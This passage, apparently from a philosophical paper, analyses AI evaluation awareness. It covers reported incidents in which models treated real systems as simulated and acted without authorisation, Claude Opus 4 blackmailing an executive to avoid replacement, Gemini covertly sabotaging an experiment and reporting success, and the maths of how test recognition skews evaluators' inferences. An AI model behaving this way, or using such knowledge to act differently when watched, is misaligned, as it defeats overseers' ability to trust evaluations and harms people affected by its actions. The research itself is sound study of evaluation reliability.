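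In July, Anthropic wrote that this had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real environments they encountered were simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, it said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written. It also reported a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows what each model wrote about its surroundings and some of the evidence it had.

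| Model | What it took its surroundings to be | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | The prompt; security certificates from issuers it did not recognise; a date in 2026, which it took as a sign of staging | The certificates were genuine; it found many real web domains |
| Internal research model | A sealed copy of the whole internet | The prompt; some replies that seemed too fast; a well-known public data store that was missing | Genuine certificates; later, the name of a real company |
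| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | The company was reachable, and its name nearly matched the fictional one | It had data on real users, and nobody had given permission |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Computers set up for the exercise | The prompt; machines that had all started at the same time | Signs that some machines were unrelated to the exercise |

Only Mythos 5 and the research model mistook the real internet for a simulation. Opus 4.7 described its target as real but was wrong about what it was permitted to do.

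At the start, treating the environment as a simulation was reasonable on most theories, because the prompt came from people in a position to know. Anthropic points out that such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target would not by itself be clear evidence either way. In the odds rule, a realistic-looking company has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The later evidence was harder to reconcile with an ordinary exercise. As an illustration, suppose that, given the prompt, the probability of a small simulated network is 98.9%, that of a complete copy of the internet is 0.1%, and that of real access by mistake is 1%. The model then sees things that a small network could not produce but that are equally likely under the other two hypotheses. The probability of real access rises to 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91%, and that of a complete copy to about 9%. A complete copy would explain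 everything the model saw, but it was very unlikely to begin with. A system that had met many elaborate simulations might reasonably start with a higher probability for the copy. If it started at 1% as well, the two hypotheses would end up equally probable, and the model would still have no basis for confidence in either.

Anthropic tested how the models had interpreted their evidence by showing the same items, one at a time, to separate copies of each model. Copies of Mythos 5 classed 79% of the items as signs of a real system, but during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly done so at only 1% of its steps. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, counting only the period in which it was deciding whether the internet was real. Anthropic concludes that both models were biased towards interpreting the evidence as signs of a simulation.

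The comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies had not seen the rest of the run, including the prompt. Someone told to expect a simulation should interpret the same item differently. A second finding avoids this problem because the prompt stayed the same throughout. Researchers paused the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might reached about 88% shortly after the model settled on its plan. By step 250 of 1,881, it fell to about 15%, although evidence that the internet was real kept accumulating.

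Outside commentators have emphasised different parts of this story. The Next Web's news article *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains how the mistake began, presenting it as a case in which the environment accidentally misled the model and the model believed it. The Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, focused on why keeping the mistaken belief was wrong, objecting in a letter to the company that Mythos 5 had reasoned its way past its own correct conclusion.

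Under simple reliabilism, the initial conclusion can be justified, like Norma's false belief about the decoy, because accepting a prompt's description of the environment normally leads to the truth. But Goldman's condition about defeaters counts against keeping it. If Mythos 5 could have considered each item separately during the run, it had another reliable process available that would have led it to abandon the conclusion. An evidentialist reaches the same verdict more directly, since the model's total evidence no longer supported the belief that the environment was simulated.

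A mistake excuses conduct only if it explains the conduct. A nurse who gives the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle has an excuse because she would have given the right one if she had known. The evidence is mixed for Mythos 5, which treated a real system as simulated. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model committed to its plan and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from taking that route, though in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated alternative. A careful person would have stopped at strong evidence, without needing to be certain. After the early stages, Mythos 5's mistake seems neither justified nor excusable.

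The research model has a somewhat better excuse, because it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and stopped when it recognised a real company. But its stopping may have been luck, since when researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. Opus 4.7's mistaken belief that it had permission did explain its conduct, since clear notices that access was forbidden greatly reduced or ended its attempts. But it had poor grounds for that belief, because when researchers asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had.

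One could use the function view to defend Mythos 5's conclusion, but one would have to show that the model's training included enough real environments for it to learn to distinguish them from simulated ones. If simulated tasks are the model's normal conditions, its tendency to infer a simulation worked well there and failed only in abnormal surroundings, as Vicki's eyesight does. But a model that described every environment as simulated would also almost always be right in training, whatever evidence it received. It would be like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees in a room kept at 20 degrees, which is always right but which we would not trust. Vicki's eyesight is better than this, because in normal conditions it distinguishes ponds with ducks from ponds without them.

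All these verdicts treat what the models wrote as a guide to what they believed, if they believed anything. Anthropic also used experimental tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the tool translated some of the model's internal activity as meaning that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool's descriptions can be inaccurate. The company adds that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

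Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction applies whether the internet is real, simulated or absent, whereas the claim about access can be false, and a model that accepts it may then misread whatever it finds. False claims about access cannot fully explain unauthorised actions, however. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took such actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

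## Telling tests from deployment, and what evaluators may infer

Vicki could not detect the vat even if she tried. An AI system may be able to detect a test, because invented firms and staged conversations often differ from real ones. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

A system's ability to tell tests from deployment matters to evaluators, who use its behaviour in a test to infer what it will do in deployment. The inference may fail if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses the difference between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. A shop assistant may suspect that a customer is an inspector without telling anyone, and he may or may not serve her more politely as a result.

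### How well systems recognise tests

The simplest way to measure recognition is to show a model the transcript of an interaction and ask whether it came from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nine models scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

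Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models, 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. A question that works well for one model may leave another close to guessing, so for each model they chose the best set of up to five questions from a list of 20. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest, so later models may well do better.

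These scores may partly reflect which model wrote the replies in a transcript, as well as how realistic the transcript is. Even in transcripts of real use, the style of the replies can reveal which model wrote them. Li and colleagues had six models write replies in real coding conversations and then judge one another's transcripts. On average, the judges classed 41% of the transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as tests, compared with 53% for the GPT models and 60% for the Gemini models, although all came from real use. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in the judgements, when it should have explained none. A benchmark whose real conversations mostly came from Claude would therefore make models look better at recognising tests than one whose real conversations came from Gemini.

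To correct for this, Li and colleagues group the real transcripts by the company whose model wrote them and by whether they are chats or agents' work. They remove the differences between the groups' typical scores, rescale the results to match scores for the judge's own family, and give them a weight of 10% in the final score. In a check on six models, this brought the scores closer to those from transcripts by the judge's own family. The range from 0.76 to 0.89 does not include this correction.

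The wording of the question can also reverse the answer. GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of transcripts from two benchmarks of practical tasks as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the motive behind them, but over 89% when they asked about the transcripts' origin. Both answers are defensible, because an evaluator can turn a task that somebody really needed done into a test. "Is this real?" can refer to the task, the people in it or the consequences, and a system may be right about one and wrong about another.

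### Cues from the task and cues from the surroundings

An evaluator who wants a more convincing test needs to know which cues reveal that it is a test. In their *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish cues in the task from cues in the environment, such as odd replies from a simulated user or computer. They built a simulation in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. The simulation copies the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, a real coding agent, and a second model simulates the user and the computer.

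They then ran ordinary tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code through the simulation, so the tasks were the same in both settings and only the environment could reveal the test. When they asked models to pick the simulated transcript out of a pair, most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The real transcripts all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but each judge had produced the simulated ones itself, so differences in writing style could have raised or lowered the scores.

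The models did better when the simulated task gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. They often explained that this situation was more sensitive and had higher stakes than the ordinary coding work. A more realistic simulation would not remove this cue. If few deployed systems ever get to sabotage safety research, a system that can do so has some reason to suspect a test.

At least in this study, current systems can hardly tell a careful simulation of ordinary coding from real coding work, but they often recognise simulations of the situations that matter most for safety. The agent at Larkfield Tools might be in either position. Checking a ledger is ordinary work, but a ledger, a staff list and an incriminating email that fit together perfectly might look staged.

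### Recognising a test and saying so

Some systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search it for mentions of tests. In the simulation by Souly and colleagues, when the models reasoned first, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned in 17.1% of cases that it might be in a test, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. Without such reasoning, the rates were 12.7% and 26.5%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not see its full reasoning.

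A model's remarks that it may be in a test are an imperfect guide to whether it believes it is in one. Souly and colleagues observed that models often raise the possibility of a test and later reason confidently as if the scene were real. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six openly available models for signs that they recognized tests without saying so. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, one stating that it was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in internal activity between the paired prompts to get a direction, then measured how far other prompts lay along it. At the best layer of every model, this measure separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test with a score above 0.7.

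The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another model read 3,000 of each model's replies to the honesty test and found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of them. Prompts that looked more test-like internally were hardly more likely to produce a mention, with correlations no stronger than 0.19, positive or negative. For four of the six models, a randomly chosen direction in the model's internal activity predicted mentions at least as well. But when the researchers pushed the activity of four models towards the test side, those models generally mentioned tests more. The internal difference can therefore affect what a model says, even though it does not predict this when the activity is left unaltered.

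It is unclear whether such a difference amounts to recognition. Norma's eyes may respond slightly differently to a plastic decoy and a real duck without her noticing that one is plastic. The measure may also partly reflect topic and form, which differ between honesty-test questions and everyday chats.

Asking the model directly can instead overstate recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model's answer afterwards does not show whether it had recognised the test while working, because the question itself may have drawn its attention to the clues. Li and colleagues therefore treat direct questioning as an upper bound on recognition and unprompted mentions as a lower bound. The upper bound holds only if models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test.

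### Whether recognition changes conduct

In one of the invented scenarios in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model manages a firm's email and learns that an executive is about to replace it with another system and that he is having an affair. The researchers arranged the scenario so that blackmail seemed to be the only way to stop him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 86% of runs when it faced only the threat of replacement, and in 96% when it also had a goal that conflicted with the firm's plans.

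The researchers then added an instruction for the model to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or in real deployment. In 500 runs, Opus 4 wrote that it was in an evaluation 324 times, that the scene was real 107 times, and neither 69 times. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it called real, but in only 6.5% of those it called an evaluation.

This does not prove that the model's view of the scene caused the difference. The researchers did not control whether it concluded that the scene was real, and something else might have led it both to call a scene real and to blackmail someone. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. The notice itself seems to have mattered, because even in the runs where the model called the scene real, it blackmailed less often than in the runs without a notice.

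An experimenter can avoid the first problem by deciding what to tell the model. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four openly available models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests, each in English and five Indian languages. Adding a note that the conversation was a formal safety test raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points on average, and for harmless ones by 3.9. A note that the company logged replies to improve its service raised refusals of harmful requests by only 2.5 points, or by 7.1 if it added that an AI safety team reviewed the logs. The models were therefore responding to more than being watched.

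*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, used a similar note to tell models they were being tested. The note greatly reduced the bias. Without it, most models showed little sign of suspecting a test. *Value Leakage* argues that silent suspicion is unlikely to explain their bias, because if the models had already suspected a test, telling them about it should have changed nothing.

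These experiments show that models act on being told about a test, but not that they behave the same way when they work it out for themselves. Garg and colleagues cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who found that spontaneous mentions of a test have limited effect on behaviour. They also cite Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who found that compliance with requests differed by more than 1% between settings in only five of 25 models.

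Another result points slightly the other way. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models an invented research project at an AI company, with an experiment they might object to. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the values the experiment depended on with zeros and reported that everything had gone well. It covertly sabotaged the work in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test, and in four of the eight in which it did not. With so few runs, we can learn almost nothing from the difference between 58% and 50%.

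Some of the conflict may come from counting a test as recognised only when the model mentions that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80 of 100 tests but mentions this in only ten. It never misbehaves in the tests it recognises, and misbehaves in two of the 20 it doesn't, so the true effect of recognition is ten percentage points. A researcher who compares the tests with and without a mention will find misconduct in none of the ten and two of the 90, a difference of about two points. A study that relies on mentions can therefore find a limited effect even if recognition matters a great deal.

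Models may also differ in how test awareness affects their behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who altered models' internal representation of being in a test. This changed safety-related behavior by different amounts and in different directions across models.

### From a suspicion to a credence

Suppose a system suspects it is being tested in 80% of tests and 10% of real uses. The suspicion is then eight times as likely in a test as in real use. But by the odds rule we applied to Norma and the laboratory, how confident the system should be that it is in a test also depends on how common tests are.

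If 1% of interactions are tests, then 10,000 interactions include 100 tests, of which the system flags 80 (80%) as tests, and 9,900 real uses, of which it flags 990 (10%). Only 80 of its 1,070 flags are correct, about 7%. If half of all interactions are tests and these rates stay the same, about 89% of its flags are correct.

| Share of interactions that are tests | Probability of a test if the system suspects one | Probability of a test if it does not |
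|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

Li and colleagues report scores that do not depend on how common tests are, so a system with a high score could still be wrong most of the times it suspected a test in deployment.

It is not obvious what share of its interactions the system should assume are simulated. A model gets mostly simulated tasks in training, but a deployed copy might deal almost entirely with real users. If that copy assumes the same share as in training, it will be too quick to treat real people as part of a test, the bias Anthropic suspects in its own models.

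When tests are rare, a system that treats a scene as real despite some suspicion is responding correctly to the probabilities, even if the scene is a test. It is like a resident of Norma's town when the laboratory takes one person in a hundred. An internalist can call its conclusion justified, but a simple reliabilist who counts only its conclusions in test settings cannot.

### What conduct in tests shows about deployment

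The evaluator has a different problem from the system. Let *f* be the rate at which the system does something bad when it takes a scene to be real, and suppose that it never does so when it takes the scene to be a test. Let *q* be the share of tests it recognises and *r* the share of real uses it mistakes for tests. It takes the remaining 1 − *q* of tests and 1 − *r* of real uses to be real, so:

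- rate of bad conduct in tests = (1 − *q*)*f*
- rate of bad conduct in deployment = (1 − *r*)*f*

If *f* is 5%, *q* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.1, the evaluator sees bad conduct in 1% of tests, but it will occur in 4.5% of real uses. An evaluator who assumes the two rates are the same will underestimate the rate in real use by a factor of 4.5. She could correct for this if she knew *q* and *r*.

The rates match when *q* equals *r*, meaning the system is as likely to suspect a test in real use as during a test. The simplest way to achieve this is to build tests that the system always takes to be real, provided it also takes every real use to be real. It then believes, if it believes anything, that Helen Marsh exists and has stolen £40,000, and the evaluator learns how it treats managers it takes to be real. The evaluator's conclusion about deployment can therefore be justified because the system's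 conclusion about Marsh is false.

But the rates can also match when the system is not deceived. If it suspects a test in 80% of tests and also in 80% of real uses, both rates are 1%. Souly and colleagues use this possibility to argue that suspicion caused by the task need not spoil a test, because the same tasks will cause the same suspicion in deployment if they come up equally often there. The argument fails for tasks that never come up in deployment, and it will also fail if those tasks become routine and systems stop finding them suspicious.

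### Where the derivation can go wrong

The assumption that the system never misbehaves in a scene it takes to be a test is too strong, since Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs that it called evaluations. Let *g* be the rate of bad conduct in scenes the system takes to be tests. The rate in tests is then (1 − *q*)*f* + *qg*, and the rate in deployment is (1 − *r*)*f* + *rg*. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

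deployment rate − test rate = (*q* − *r*)(*f* − *g*)

The gap disappears if the system cannot tell tests from real use, or if its belief about which one it is in doesn't affect its behavior. In Anthropic's replays of the July incidents, for example, Mythos 5 went ahead just as often when it wrote that its target might be real. If *g* is larger than *f*, because the system believes nothing matters in a simulation, tests make the system look worse than it is.

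| Case | *q* | *r* | *f* | *g* | Rate in tests | Rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.8 | 0.1 | 5% | 0% | 1% | 4.5% |
| The system never suspects a test | 0 | 0 | 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| It suspects one equally often in both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| It holds back at the slightest suspicion | 0.99 | 0.6 | 5% | 0% | 0.05% | 2% |
| It behaves worse in what it takes to be tests | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 8.2% | 1.9% |

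The fourth row covers Souly and colleagues' worry that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it. Such a model treats a scene as a test on very weak evidence. It misses many opportunities for sabotage in deployment, but it behaves well in almost every test, and its sabotage rate in deployment is 40 times its rate in tests. The evaluator therefore needs to know how much suspicion it takes to change the model's conduct, which may be much less than it takes for the model to answer "test" when asked.

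The derivation also assumes that the system is equally likely to recognise every test. Suppose half the tests are ordinary tasks, of which it recognises 10%, and half offer an opportunity for sabotage, of which it recognises 90%. It sabotages 10% of the opportunities it takes to be real and never misbehaves in the ordinary tasks. On average, *q* is 0.5 and *f* is 5%, so the formula predicts bad conduct in 2.5% of tests. The true figure is 0.5%, because the system recognises most of the tests in which it might have misbehaved. The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that actual tests may have this pattern.

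Finally, *f* may differ between tests and deployment. Anthropic designed the email scene to leave the model no good alternative to blackmail, and Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for scenes in which models failed. Both warn against treating their figures as deployment rates. Choosing scenes this way makes behavior look worse in tests than in deployment, which may partly offset the effect of recognition or even outweigh it. An evaluator who knows only the rate in her tests cannot tell which effect is larger.

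A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the system does nothing bad in 300 tests. If its true rate of bad behavior in tests were 1%, it would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of such a record, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But with *q* at 0.8 and *r* at 0.1, the rate in deployment could still be as high as 4.5%. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of their four models, and partly for this reason they call the result only initial evidence about the new one. The new model and Sonnet 4.5 also frequently refused to help with safety research, and a refusal does not show what a model would have done had it accepted.

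The evaluator needs *q* and *r* to correct her figures, but both are hard to measure. How often the model mentions being tested gives a rough lower bound on *q*, and asking it directly gives a rough upper bound, but the two can be far apart. If the bounds are 0.2 and 0.9, *r* is 0, and bad conduct occurs in 1% of tests, the rate in deployment could be anything from 1.25% to 10%. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a new model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the results were unreliable.

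### Computational reliabilism

A model performs too many computations for evaluators to avoid these difficulties by reading through them all. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) discuss the same obstacle in computer simulations. They call a process epistemically opaque to a person if she cannot access and check every step of the justification for its result. If justification required such checking, scientists would rarely be justified in believing their simulations' results.

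Durán and Formanek reply with computational reliabilism, a form of process reliabilism. On this view, a researcher can be justified in believing the result of an opaque simulation if the simulation is a reliable process. Evidence of reliability can come from four sources:

- verifying and validating the simulation;
- checking that its results are robust when the details vary;
- its history of successes and failures;
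- the knowledge of experts.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning. Someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and an algorithm is reliable if it has a propensity to produce mostly true outputs. Like Madison, Durán denies that a good track record is enough.

One of Durán's examples is a program that sorted over 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals with about 95% accuracy. When its designers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that the program's classification justifies anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Reliabilists ask for a process that is usually right, but the 95% figure applies to one collection of photographs, and Durán doubts that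 the program would do as well on a larger and more varied one. He means reliability over "an appropriate range of cases", so he too has to say which circumstances count.

An evaluator who infers good conduct in deployment from good conduct in tests also relies on a method, and we can ask how reliable it is. The four sources help less here than they do with a weather simulation. A system that recognises tests may behave better during validation, whereas a weather simulation's forecasts do not improve when someone is validating them. Varying the tests does not help if the system recognises all the variants. A history of success helps if it comes from deployment and people there would notice bad conduct. Experts can estimate *q* and *r*, but so far only roughly.

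A record can also go out of date. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) discusses systems that developers update and whose data change over time. It considers whether we should defer to the more reliable party when a user and a system disagree, and concludes that computational reliabilism cannot yet settle such disagreements. Evaluators face the same problem, because a new version of a system may recognise tests that the old one took to be real.

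An evaluator who has never heard of evaluation awareness might test a system that behaves well only in tests, and conclude that it is safe. A system that always behaved well would have produced the same results, so her position is much like Vicki's. A simple reliabilist will say that her conclusion is unjustified, because her method often leads to error with systems like this one. An internalist will say that it is justified, because it fits all her evidence.

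The disagreement mostly disappears once she reads the measurements. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes the reasons that a reliable system gives its users as defeasible, meaning further information can remove them. The measurements are such information. They give her an undercutting defeater, because they suggest that the system's good conduct in tests may be a poor guide to its conduct in deployment, not that it behaves badly there. Internalists and reliabilists can then agree that she should suspend judgement until she has evidence that the system did not recognise the tests, that it would have behaved the same way if it had, or that it behaves well in deployment.
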